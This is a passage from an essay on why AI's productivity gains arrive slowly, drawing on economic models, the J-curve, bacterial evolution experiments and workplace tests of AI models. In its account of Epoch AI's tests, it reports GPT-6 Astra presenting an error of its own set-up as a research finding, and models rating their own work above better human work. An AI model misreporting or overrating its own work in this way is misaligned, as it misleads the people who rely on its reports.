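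Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and spends $5 of it on tasks that a new tool makes 30 percent cheaper. The tool frees $1.50 worth of labour and equipment to produce something else, so output rises by about 1.5 percent. If the tool did the tasks for free, it would free all $5, and output would rise by about 5.3 percent as long as people kept buying the same mix of goods. The theorem is less reliable for changes this large. The gain can be bigger if the lower price leads people to use far more of the service.

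The gain also arrives gradually. If the tool spreads along the logistic curve above, the share of users rises from 6 to 11 percent between years 6 and 7, which adds 0.08 percent to output. In the fastest year it adds about 0.25 percent. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so the tool could work as well as its makers promised without anyone seeing its effect in the national accounts.

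### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

The best-known use of this approach for AI is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He multiplies three numbers:

- AI could affect 20 percent of labour tasks, weighted by the wages paid for them.
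- Firms could profitably use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within the period.
- The average saving on each of these tasks is 14.4 percent of its total cost. Experiments found savings of about 27 percent on labour, and labour is only part of the cost.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6 percent of tasks, and a 14.4 percent saving on those tasks gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He assumes that at most 73 percent of the affected tasks are this easy and that AI saves about a quarter as much on the rest. He expects output to rise more than productivity, by 0.93 to 1.16 percent in his main calculation, because firms also invest more.

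The number that depends most directly on timing is the 23 percent. The study of which tasks AI could affect doesn't date the effects, so Acemoglu takes the share that firms will find profitable from a separate study of computer vision, software that interprets images. That may be a poor guide to language models. A firm often has to build or adapt a vision system for each task, whereas it can use one language model for many. Here is how the result changes with the assumptions:

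| Tasks AI can affect | Profitable share of those | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 100% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

An April 2024 draft put the gain at 0.71 percent over the decade. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that he would find 0.71 percentage points plausible as an addition to growth every year, which comes to about 7 percent over ten years. As the table indicates, using AI profitably for every task on Acemoglu's list would not produce a gain that large. AI would also have to do many more kinds of task, save much more on each, or contribute in some way that the calculation leaves out.

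*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four ways Acemoglu says AI can raise productivity, and asks why his result is so far below those of other economists. His main estimate covers only two of the four, taking over tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It omits improvements to work that machines already do, because he says language models affect different tasks. It also omits new tasks, though he says these could raise productivity more. He leaves out faster scientific progress because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years, so his estimate would miss them if they happened.

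The estimates of cost savings are also out of date, since they come from experiments in 2023 with models several generations older than today's. Acemoglu's framework can accommodate better models with new numbers, but it is harder to adapt if AI mainly changes what people produce rather than the cost of producing it.

He also warns that measured output could rise without making people better off. Some new uses of AI, such as manipulative advertising or computer attacks, generate revenue while doing harm. In a calculation he calls very speculative, measured output rises by 2 percent while welfare falls by the equivalent of a 0.72 percent cut in consumption.

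### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can also miss valuable output. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists have called this the productivity paradox ever since. The paradox came up again with AI. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a set of workshop slides, contrasts rapid progress in image recognition and protein folding with a long slowdown in productivity. Australian output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by 1.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, and productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

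Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had already proposed a partial explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to train staff, redesign jobs, clean up data and write their own procedures. This work creates assets that last for years, but national accounts record few of them as investment. At first, then, the statistics include the labour but not most of what it produces. Later the assets help to produce goods that the statistics do include, and there is little recorded investment to explain the extra output.

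In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, ten of them stop making goods and prepare for a new technology, creating assets worth what they cost, 10 units a year. From year 4, all 100 make goods again, and the 30 units of assets add 6 units a year to their output.

| | Before | Years 1–3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods, which the statistics count | 100 | 90 | 106 |
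| New assets, which they don't | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Productivity with the assets counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 10 percent and then jumping by 18 percent, in a J shape, even though the economy was equally productive throughout. The 6 extra units are real, but they are the return on the earlier 30 units of investment. If the technology also made the economy more productive, the official figures would understate that improvement at first and overstate it later.

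*The Productivity J-Curve*, a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), estimates these hidden assets for computers and software in the United States. With the assets included, total factor productivity was 11.3 percent higher than in the official figures at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. The paper also reports that software accounted for more of the effect than hardware, and that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

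These figures don't do much to explain the slowdown after 2004. The correction added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017. By 2004 it had already added 11.3 percent to the level of productivity, which would have taken at least 34 years at the later rate. Firms had few computers before 1970, so the correction probably added more each year before 2004 than after, which would make the slowdown slightly larger. The hidden assets may well be real, but they imply that productivity was higher all along, not that it kept growing at its old rate.

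### Evidence from American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of the J-curve for AI. It uses data on American factories for 2017 and 2021, collected with the Census Bureau. Factories that adopted AI for industrial uses lost productivity at first and gained in the medium term. The Census Bureau's version of the paper (2025) reports that profitability also fell in the short run.

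McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment, not only to mismeasurement. Adopting factories accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. The unfinished goods suggest that production was poorly coordinated while the factories changed their methods, as happened when factories reorganised around electric motors. Unlike in the example of the 100 workers, whose economy lost nothing, some of the dip was probably a real loss, which no correction to the statistics would remove. The fall in profits alone doesn't show a real loss, because a firm that pays for training also reports lower profits that year, even if the training is a good investment.

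Early adopters later grew faster on average only if they survived their initial losses. A manager deciding whether to adopt AI doesn't know whether the firm will survive them, so the survivors' gains overstate what the manager should expect.

The data also predate ChatGPT. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, surveyed about 28,500 factories and found that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021. The figure was far lower when weighted by how intensively factories used it. So, as in Hulten's theorem, even a substantial gain among adopters would have added little to national output. Language models need different preparation from systems on a production line, so their dip could be shallower, deeper or absent.

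### When a J-curve is only an excuse

The J-curve can account for almost any result. Rising productivity can be read as the gains from AI arriving, and flat or falling productivity as firms investing for gains still to come. In its early years, a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same as one that soon will. To be useful, the theory has to specify how much hidden investment there is and when the gains should appear.

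We can check whether hidden investment is large enough to explain weak productivity figures. If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth and the official figures show none of it, hidden investment must rise by about 1 percent of output every year, reaching 5 percent after five years. In the United States, that would be roughly $1.5 trillion a year, or the equivalent of one worker in twenty preparing for AI full time. Hidden investment would have to keep rising, because if it held steady at 5 percent, measured output would grow as fast as total output. An increase that large should appear in surveys of how workers spend their time, training budgets and spending on in-house software. If it doesn't, hidden investment can't be the reason for the weak figures.

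Researchers can check the timing by comparing firms, since those that started preparing earlier should come out of the productivity dip earlier. For language models, they could match firms that began using them heavily in 2023 and 2024 with similar firms that didn't, and compare output per worker in 2028. They would have to include firms that closed before then and check that the comparison firms hadn't caught up by copying the early users. If the early users were still no more productive, it would be hard to argue that their gains were merely delayed.

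## Capabilities that need further inventions

A new trait or technology may have little effect at first because it needs something else that doesn't exist yet. This explains some slow starts that aren't due to arithmetic or bad measurement. Palaeontologists have to use fossils and family trees to infer what was missing, but biologists have watched a population of laboratory bacteria acquire what it lacked.

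### The bacteria that came to eat citrate

In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, researchers move twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to fresh liquid every day. The liquid contains a small amount of glucose, which the bacteria live on, and about twelve molecules of citrate for every one of glucose. The citrate is there because of a 1950 recipe, which included it to improve a method that used penicillin to isolate certain mutants. Later laboratories copied the recipe even though they didn't need the citrate. The original bacteria could not feed on citrate under these conditions.

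After 31,500 generations, or about 15 years, a cell in one population evolved the ability to use it. None of the other eleven populations had done so after 30 years. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, describe the change in three steps:

- **Potentiation.** Earlier mutations made it more likely that the bacteria would evolve the ability.
- **Actualisation.** An accidental duplication of a stretch of chromosome put a copy of a gene called *citT* next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The gene's protein brings citrate into the cell and sends out related compounds, such as succinate, in exchange.
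- **Refinement.** The first citrate eaters could use only a small fraction of the citrate each day. Another mutation then turned on a gene whose protein brings succinate back into the cell, which can exchange it for citrate again. By about 33,000 generations, cells that could use all the citrate had taken over the population.

The original bacteria already had the *citT* gene, so the new ability was partly a latent capability, meaning one that a system has but nobody has yet put to use. Nearly all the delay came before the ability first appeared. Refining it then took only about 1,500 generations, less than a year at the experiment's average pace.

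Zachary Blount and colleagues investigated that long wait by rerunning evolution from bacteria saved at different dates. In these replays, citrate use evolved again only rarely, and more often in bacteria from later dates. No strain from before generation 20,000 evolved it. By then the population had split into three branches. All three produced citrate eaters in the replays, but the branch that had done so in the original experiment produced them more often. This suggests that at least two earlier changes made citrate use more likely to evolve, one that all three branches shared and one that only the successful branch had. Because citrate use evolved so rarely, even over months, the replays don't prove that the early strains couldn't have evolved it.

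Leon and colleagues used a faster method, inserting a switched-on *citT* gene into saved strains and growing each one in competition with the same strain without it. The gene gave an advantage of 2.4 percent in the strain that had been about to evolve citrate use. In the original ancestor it gave about 1 percent, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, reducing competitive fitness by more than 20 percent in five of them.

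So the famous mutation was probably slightly useful from the first day, but it failed to take hold because other mutations, which helped the bacteria grow on glucose, were more useful. By the ratio method we used for the spread of technologies, a strain with an advantage of *s* doubles its ratio to its rivals about every 1/*s* generations. Growing from one cell in ten million to half the population takes 23 doublings, which is 2,300 generations with a 1 percent advantage but only 230 with a 10 percent advantage. If a rival with a 10 percent advantage (an assumed figure) appears in the meantime, it takes over long before the citrate eater is common. These bacteria don't swap genes, so the citrate eater's lineage dies out.

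Some of the glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. A weak citrate eater could survive long enough to be refined only after further mutations had undone that harm and improvements on glucose had slowed. Leon and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the population had become more favourable to citrate eaters, and found no sign of it.

New technologies compete with improvements to what people already use. A company might choose between an AI tool that answers one customer query in twenty and a better search page for its help site. That year, the search page may well be the right choice, but if the company organises its records around the page, the AI tool becomes harder to add later.

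### Potentiation and synnovation

Erwin applies the term potentiation to the whole history of life, but the citrate experiment is stronger evidence of potentiation than any fossil sequence, because researchers could rerun it from different starting points. The experiment is consistent with his remark that nobody can identify a potentiating change in advance, because Blount and colleagues knew what to look for only after one population had evolved the ability to use citrate.

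*Approaches to Macroevolution* describes two more terms, coined by Michael Donoghue and Michael Sanderson. A "synnovation" is a chain of novelties that together bring about diversification, and a "confluence" is a combination of novelties with outside events. The icefishes' antifreeze, lighter bones and stores of fat would make up a synnovation, and adding the cooling of the Southern Ocean would make it a confluence. The terms are useful because people tend to credit the most striking link in the chain, which for AI is usually a demonstration, and so they measure the delay from when that link appears.

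### Small failure rates in long jobs

Reliability is an obvious candidate for what AI still lacks. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a job by taking one action after another, gets each step right with probability *p*. If failures are independent, a job of *n* steps that must all be right succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Job length at which half of attempts succeed |
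|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

A developer needs the 20-step job to work only once to demonstrate it, which takes about three tries if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time. A company that wants the whole job done correctly 95 percent of the time needs each step to succeed 99.74 percent of the time, so the error rate per step has to fall nearly twentyfold, from 5 percent to about 0.26 percent. If developers halved the error rate every six months (again an assumption), the company would wait a little over two years after the demonstration, even if it had no other reason to delay.

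### When this sum misleads

The formula assumes that nobody notices mistakes. Suppose an automatic test catches four out of five errors, and the agent redoes each step until the test passes. The chance of an undetected error falls from 5 percent per step to about 1 percent, and the 20-step job succeeds 81 percent of the time instead of 36. Software tests are easy to run, which is one reason AI does better on long programming jobs than its raw error rate would suggest.

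Not every error ruins a job. The research group Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that requires a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at base difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest setting, which leaves less room for poor choices. Many ordinary jobs are closer to the base setting, because small errors such as a clumsy sentence in an internal memo rarely matter.

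Retrying the whole job also helps, as long as someone can recognise a good result. Four independent attempts at a job with a 36 percent success rate give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But failures often aren't independent, because whatever caused the first one is still there on the next try. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added each tried 2,876 items three times. On 461 items, every attempt by every model failed. If each attempt had had an independent 20 percent chance of success, all 24 attempts would have failed on only about 14 items.

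Correlated failures make retries less useful but can make adoption easier. An overall success rate of 36 percent could mean that the agent always succeeds at about a third of the jobs and always fails at the rest. A company that can identify that third beforehand could hand those jobs over immediately, but otherwise it has to check everything the agent does.

### AI models doing one employer's work

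Epoch AI has also tried to measure how ready models are for real work by giving them its own employees' tasks. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get, and attempted each task once without human help. Graders checked the results against a list of what Epoch expects from a human employee.

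In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these requirements on average. They don't take this to mean the work is 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

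The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but produced a graph so crowded that it was hard to read. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

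In the next round, published on November 17, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data center. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

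An average of 82 percent with no task passed may seem contradictory, but it's what we should expect if every requirement has to be met. Take a task with ten requirements, each of which a model meets independently with the same probability:

| Each requirement met | All ten met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 65 to 82 percent changes almost nothing for an employer who wants to hand the task over completely, while the smaller rise from 82 to 95 percent turns rare success into frequent success. The actual curve will be less regular because real requirements differ in difficulty.

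*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crashing waves", which are abrupt jumps in ability on small sets of tasks, from "rising tides", which are continuous improvements across many tasks. If employers adopt AI for a task only when its ability passes some threshold, continuous improvement can still produce sudden changes in use.

Epoch's researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Quality was evidently the main obstacle, since Epoch started using the model for this soon after it was good enough. The same may not be true of a hospital or a bank, because Epoch is a small organisation whose staff study AI for a living.

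Epoch's test is small and allows only one attempt and no help. The Remote Labor Index gives a second measurement, based on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best score at 2.5 percent when the index came out and at 15.8 percent for the later Claude Fable 5. The AI's work still fell short of the professional's on more than four projects in five.

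### How long a task models can finish

Another way to track reliability is to measure the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, popularised a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a given model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Because the model fails half of its attempts at such tasks, a long time horizon is weaker evidence of usability than it seems.

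Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of work. If it finishes eight-hour tasks half the time, it finishes tasks of about two and a half hours 80 percent of the time, and it reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about seven minutes. The task length at 50 percent success is therefore 69 times the length at 99 percent, a gap of just over six doublings. If the task length that models can handle at a given success rate doubles every six months, they would reach 99 percent success on eight-hour tasks about three years after reaching 50 percent. If it doubles every three months, the delay would be about a year and a half. Real errors don't arrive at a constant rate, but the example shows how a model that can do a day's work half the time may still be too unreliable for ten-minute tasks that require 99 percent success.

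How long an agent runs differs from how long a person would take to do the same task. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a run on its programming benchmark MirrorCode in which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56 percent of the benchmark. Runs this long make it less practical to repeat a task several times, which is one way to handle unreliability. Four attempts cost almost nothing for a five-minute job but $10,400 for a job like this, and someone still has to spend time deciding which of the four is right.

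### Which missing piece matters most

People who agree that AI's abilities are incomplete still disagree about what is missing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, judges that Anthropic's newest model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or invented facts. Yet on *HumanSightBench*, models answered only 4.6 to 27.5 percent of the counting questions correctly. These results are compatible, because the benchmark tests only vision, while Mollick was judging a much wider range of work.

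Slips and poor judgement need different remedies. Retries and automatic tests remove slips, but they would not have helped GPT-6 Astra with its pilot experiment, because nothing in the software failed. The agent needed to consider that its own set-up might be wrong, and a second attempt by an agent with the same weakness might well have ended the same way.

Others point to learning on the job. New employees make fewer mistakes over time as colleagues correct them and they learn how the workplace operates. Suppose a new hire gets 10 percent of tasks wrong and halves that every month, while an AI model gets 5 percent wrong and stays there. Their error rates are equal after one month, and after three months the employee makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model. A firm can have the model read notes on past corrections, but that helps only if the model applies them. Epoch AI tested something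 close to this with a complex board game, and *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience.

Epoch's tests of office work could not reveal this weakness, because each model got only one attempt. They compared a model's first attempt with the standard for an employee. A capable person given the same briefing might also have failed some of the tasks on the first day and passed them by the tenth.

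The results on freelance projects suggest that AI's inability to learn on the job is not its main obstacle, at least for now. A freelancer on a one-off project also starts without knowing the client's habits, so if this inability were the main obstacle, models should do much better on such projects than in long-term roles. Yet the best model matched the professional on fewer than one project in six.

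The evidence on checking comes from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that AI agents completed between 4 and 68 percent of the simplest jobs in Upwork's test. Feedback from human experts raised the completion rate, but it took substantially more time and never made the agents reliable across all the jobs. Upwork has a commercial interest in this result because it now sells work that people and AI do together. The test covered only simple jobs, and harder ones would probably need more checking.

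Checking is the piece that the others depend on most. The gain from 36 to 81 percent in the 20-step example came entirely from a test that caught errors, and four attempts are worth more than one only if somebody can pick the best. A model can learn from a mistake only if the mistake is detected. When an AI rates its own work above better human work, as the models at Epoch did, a person has to do the checking. That person may need enough skill to do the job themselves, and their time limits how much work the AI can take over. That limit doesn't apply where a machine can do the checking, as in much of programming.

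None of this covers work that people do with their hands. Mollick's definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, and he notes that for most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. In Acemoglu's calculation, better reliability and cheaper checking would raise the share of affected tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI, whereas machines that could act in the physical world would raise the number of tasks AI can affect. An AI that never made a mistake on a screen would still leave most of a nurse's or an electrician's working day unchanged. Physical action will also take longer to spread once it works, because somebody has to build, install and maintain every robot, while a company can put a better model on all its computers in a day.

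## Capabilities that wait for suitable surroundings

Some capabilities are good enough from the start but have little effect until their surroundings offer a use for them and allow it. Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Zurich, thinks such delays are common in nature. He named his hypothesis after the White Knight in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking Glass*, whose horse wears anklets to guard against shark bites.

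According to the White-Knight hypothesis, the environment often does more than mutation to limit how soon organisms gain useful new traits. If organisms already have many abilities they can't use, a change of environment can make one useful at once, and environments can change much faster than new mutations arise. Wagner's examples include grasses, which spread when the climate dried, and lucinid clams, which multiplied after seagrasses had created suitable mud. Mutation was the limit for the bacteria that took 31,500 generations to start eating citrate, since the citrate was there from the first day.

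### Abilities that arise as by-products

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, often have unused abilities. Many drive one main reaction and others weakly. Wagner reports that 37 percent of the metabolic enzymes in *E. coli* have such side reactions. Together, the known side reactions could let the bacterium live in 19 environments where it otherwise couldn't, and grow better in 31.

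Because side reactions are weak, bacteria usually need further mutations to make good use of them, but these mutations can arise quickly. *Enzyme promiscuity shapes adaptation to novel growth substrates* describes *E. coli* populations that evolved to grow on five foods the species can't normally use, in some cases after about 20 generations. Comparing this with citrate's 31,500 generations is a little unfair, because the researchers chose foods that a computer model of the side reactions predicted the bacteria could evolve to use.

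Bacteria can also resist drugs that their ancestors never encountered. *First genome sequence and functional profiling of Psychrobacter SC65A.3* reports that a bacterium from 5,000-year-old cave ice resists ten antibiotics, including fluoroquinolones, which are synthetic.

A stronger claim, that bacteria can live on antibiotics as food, is disputed. *Antibiotics feed bacteria* (Gawrylewski, 2008) reported that a team at Harvard had found hundreds of soil bacteria that could, some of which lived on 13 to 17 of the 18 drugs tested. Walsh, Amyes and Duffy tried to reproduce this in *Challenging the concept of bacteria subsisting on antibiotics* (2013) and also found bacteria that survived high doses, but their closer analysis cast doubt on whether the bacteria were feeding on the drugs. Wagner's hypothesis doesn't depend on the answer, because being able to survive a poison that nobody has made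 yet is already an unused ability.

Karve and Wagner (2021), in *Multiple Novel Traits without Immediate Benefits Originate in Bacteria*, watched unused abilities appear in the laboratory. They grew populations of *E. coli*, each in one of five antibiotics, until each population could grow at a dose that had killed 90 percent of its ancestors, which took 12 to 24 days. They then tested the evolved bacteria in 236 other toxic environments. Depending on the antibiotic, the bacteria could grow in 16 to 34 environments where their ancestors couldn't. Many of these poisons attack the cell in a different way from the drug the bacteria had evolved in, so resistance to similar drugs doesn't explain the result. Single mutations seem to have had several effects.

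In a second experiment, reported in *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation*, Karve and Wagner (2022) tested what increases the number of unused abilities. They compared ordinary *E. coli* with a strain that mutates 22 times as fast. In single antibiotics, the fast-mutating strain accumulated three to twelve times as many mutations but didn't gain more unused abilities than the ordinary strain. Both strains gained more unused abilities in mixtures of three or five antibiotics than in single ones.

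The populations in mixtures also evolved for longer, about 600 generations compared with 100 to 200. To allow for this, Karve and Wagner compared ordinary bacteria from mixtures with fast-mutating bacteria from single drugs, which had accumulated similar numbers of mutations. The bacteria from mixtures still had more unused abilities, but that comparison covers only eight environments. The experiment addresses how bacteria acquire unused abilities, while the White-Knight hypothesis also claims that waiting for the right environment is often what delays success.

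### Wagner's model

Wagner's model describes when the environment is the main limit. Imagine a universe of *U* possible foods. An organism can use some of them, and its environment contains some of them. Let pO be the probability that the organism can use any given food, and pE the probability that the environment contains it. If the two are independent, the expected numbers are:

- usable and present: *U* · pO · pE
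- usable but absent: *U* · pO · (1 − pE)
- present but unusable: *U* · pE · (1 − pO)

The usable but absent foods are the organism's unused abilities, which only a change in the environment can make useful. For the foods that are present but unusable, the organism needs a mutation. Here are the numbers for 100 foods, first for a versatile organism in a poor environment and then for a specialist in a rich one:

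| | pO = 0.4, pE = 0.1 | pO = 0.1, pE = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable and present | 4 | 4 |
| Usable but absent | 36 | 6 |
| Present but unusable | 6 | 36 |
| Neither | 54 | 54 |

Both organisms live on four foods, but for different reasons. The first is mainly environment-limited, because a change in its environment could give it 36 more foods, while mutations could give it only 6. The second is mainly mutation-limited. Wagner's own calculation leaves out organisms that can't use any food in their environment, since they would die. With these numbers, that applies to less than 2 percent of organisms, so leaving them out barely changes the results.

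The assumption of independence is unrealistic, as Wagner acknowledges, because an enzyme's side reactions tend to involve chemicals similar to its main one, and similar chemicals may well occur together. But it doesn't affect which limit is larger. Suppose the organism can use 40 foods and the environment contains 10. If all 10 are usable, 30 usable foods are absent and no unusable ones are present. If only one is usable, 39 usable foods are absent and 9 unusable ones are present. The difference is 30 either way, because it depends only on how many foods the organism can use and how many the environment contains.

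Both probabilities are probably small in nature. *E. coli* can live on at least 54 carbon sources, which is a lot for a bacterium but few compared with the thousands of molecules that could in principle serve. So most organisms could probably benefit from both kinds of change.

### Wheels, light bulbs and pacemakers

Wagner extends the idea to technology. People in Mesoamerica knew the wheel long before Europeans arrived, but they used it mostly on small toys and ritual objects. He thinks the likely reasons are rough terrain and a lack of large animals to pull carts. That can't be the whole explanation, because people can push wheelbarrows themselves. But if draught animals were what was missing, nobody in Mesoamerica could have supplied them, so wider use of the wheel could have been delayed indefinitely.

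Thomas Edison's light bulb also lacked suitable surroundings, but Edison could build them. Bulbs were of little use until homes and offices had electricity, and Wagner suggests that Edison may have contributed more by supplying it than by improving the bulb. His company opened the Pearl Street power station in 1882, three years after he demonstrated his lamp. An environment-limited technology can therefore take a few years or many centuries to come into use, depending on whether anyone can supply what is missing and expects to profit from it.

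*Sleeping Beauties* (2021), a summary of a lecture by Wagner from the South African institute STIAS, adds the cardiac pacemaker, which inventors developed from the late 1800s and doctors dismissed as a gadget until the 1950s. This case is less clear because pacemakers also improved. The first implanted ones, in the late 1950s, relied on transistors, which had been invented less than a dozen years earlier. Doctors may have been slow to accept a good device, or they may have been right to reject the early ones.

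We can't rerun history to settle such cases. Wagner admits that his examples from technology and the fossil record give only "anecdotal" support, and that nothing better may be possible there. Microbes are easier to study because researchers can test a bacterium on hundreds of foods at once, though it is harder to find out which foods its natural environment contains.

### The model applied to AI

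Wagner's model can be extended to AI, though he doesn't do this himself. Let *U* be all the tasks in some line of work. The organism's set becomes the tasks that an AI model can do to the required standard, and the environment's set becomes the tasks that firms, law and infrastructure let it do. A task is in the second set if, for example, the firm has connected the model to the right records, the law allows the model to be involved, and somebody is willing to be responsible for the result.

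In a March 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in American computing and mathematics jobs, but that people's use of Claude covered 33 percent. The study also mentions authorising drug refills, a task that a model could in theory speed up but that Anthropic had never seen Claude do.

Treated as counts out of 100 tasks, these figures seem to point clearly to the surroundings. There would be 61 tasks that models can do and people don't use them for, and at most 6 that the surroundings allow but models can't do. But the 94 percent comes from ratings made in 2023 of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. That is a much lower bar than doing the task to an employer's standard, which the best models still didn't manage on any task in Epoch AI's tests. The conclusion changes if we use a stricter standard:

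| Tasks models can do, out of 100 | Of these, not in use | Tasks models can't do |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 61 | 6 |
| 70 | 37 | 30 |
| 40 | 7 | 60 |

In the last row, better models could matter far more than better surroundings. How much more depends on how many of the 60 tasks the surroundings would allow, which nobody has counted. People who think AI is held back by its surroundings and people who think it isn't good enough yet may therefore agree about how much people use AI but disagree about what counts as being able to do a task.

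The 33 percent is also uncertain. Anthropic gave only half weight to tasks that people do together with Claude, so the share of tasks with some use could be as high as 66 percent. The figure also leaves out other companies' models. Anthropic attributes the gap both to limits of the models and to legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks.

An important flaw in the comparison with bacteria is that Wagner's model assumes an organism benefits from any available food it can use. A firm might not use an AI model for a task the model does well, even when nothing prevents it, because the saving is too small or nobody has thought of it. Some of the 61 tasks are probably of this kind.

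### Abilities found after a model's release

When a company releases an AI model, it doesn't know everything the model can do. In a March 2023 remark posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" whose extent neither OpenAI nor its partners knew, and that people would discover it over the following years. He added that the full range of possible misuses was therefore also unknown.

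The clearest evidence for latent capability comes from changing only the prompt. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, and an existing OpenAI model's score on one set of them rose from 18 to 79 percent. The model could already solve most of the problems, but only with the right prompt.

Other abilities appear when a model gets better tools. Programmers use Claude through Claude Code, a harness, which is software that gives a model files, tools and instructions. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that changes to this harness, rather than the model's release in November 2025, made Claude Opus 4.5 so useful for programming. He gives no measurements, and the new model and the new harness reached users at about the same time, so users couldn't tell from experience which one made the difference.

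In *The Overhang* (2026), Ethan Mollick describes asking GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book without saying how to make it. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that he hadn't known it could operate.

Once people discover a latent ability, developers can strengthen it. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports Clark's account of how Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Researchers had drawn such abilities out of existing models, and Anthropic concluded that the next very large model would probably have them without special effort. Bacteria likewise turned weak side reactions into efficient ones through further mutations.

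Whether these were changes in the capability or in its surroundings depends on what we count as the system. A better harness changes the surroundings if the system is the model alone, but it improves the capability if the system is the product customers buy. For estimating delays, it is more useful to ask how long the missing piece takes to supply. Anyone can change a prompt in a minute, and a developer can update a harness for all its users overnight, but a new law may take years.

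### The dispute over capability overhang

By 2026, "capability overhang" had come to include well-known but underused abilities as well as undiscovered ones. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how the typical person uses them.

OpenAI measured the gap by counting the units of text ChatGPT generated for each person while reasoning. Among subscribers to the same plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Each of their messages used almost three times as much, and the rest of the difference came from sending more messages. OpenAI also found that 19 percent of active users of its paid business product had never used its data analysis feature.

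heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* calls the report partly advertising, because OpenAI would profit from more use. It objects that people who never analyse data may have no data to analyse, that AI may not be ready for use everywhere, and that the figures don't show that using more reasoning makes anyone more productive.

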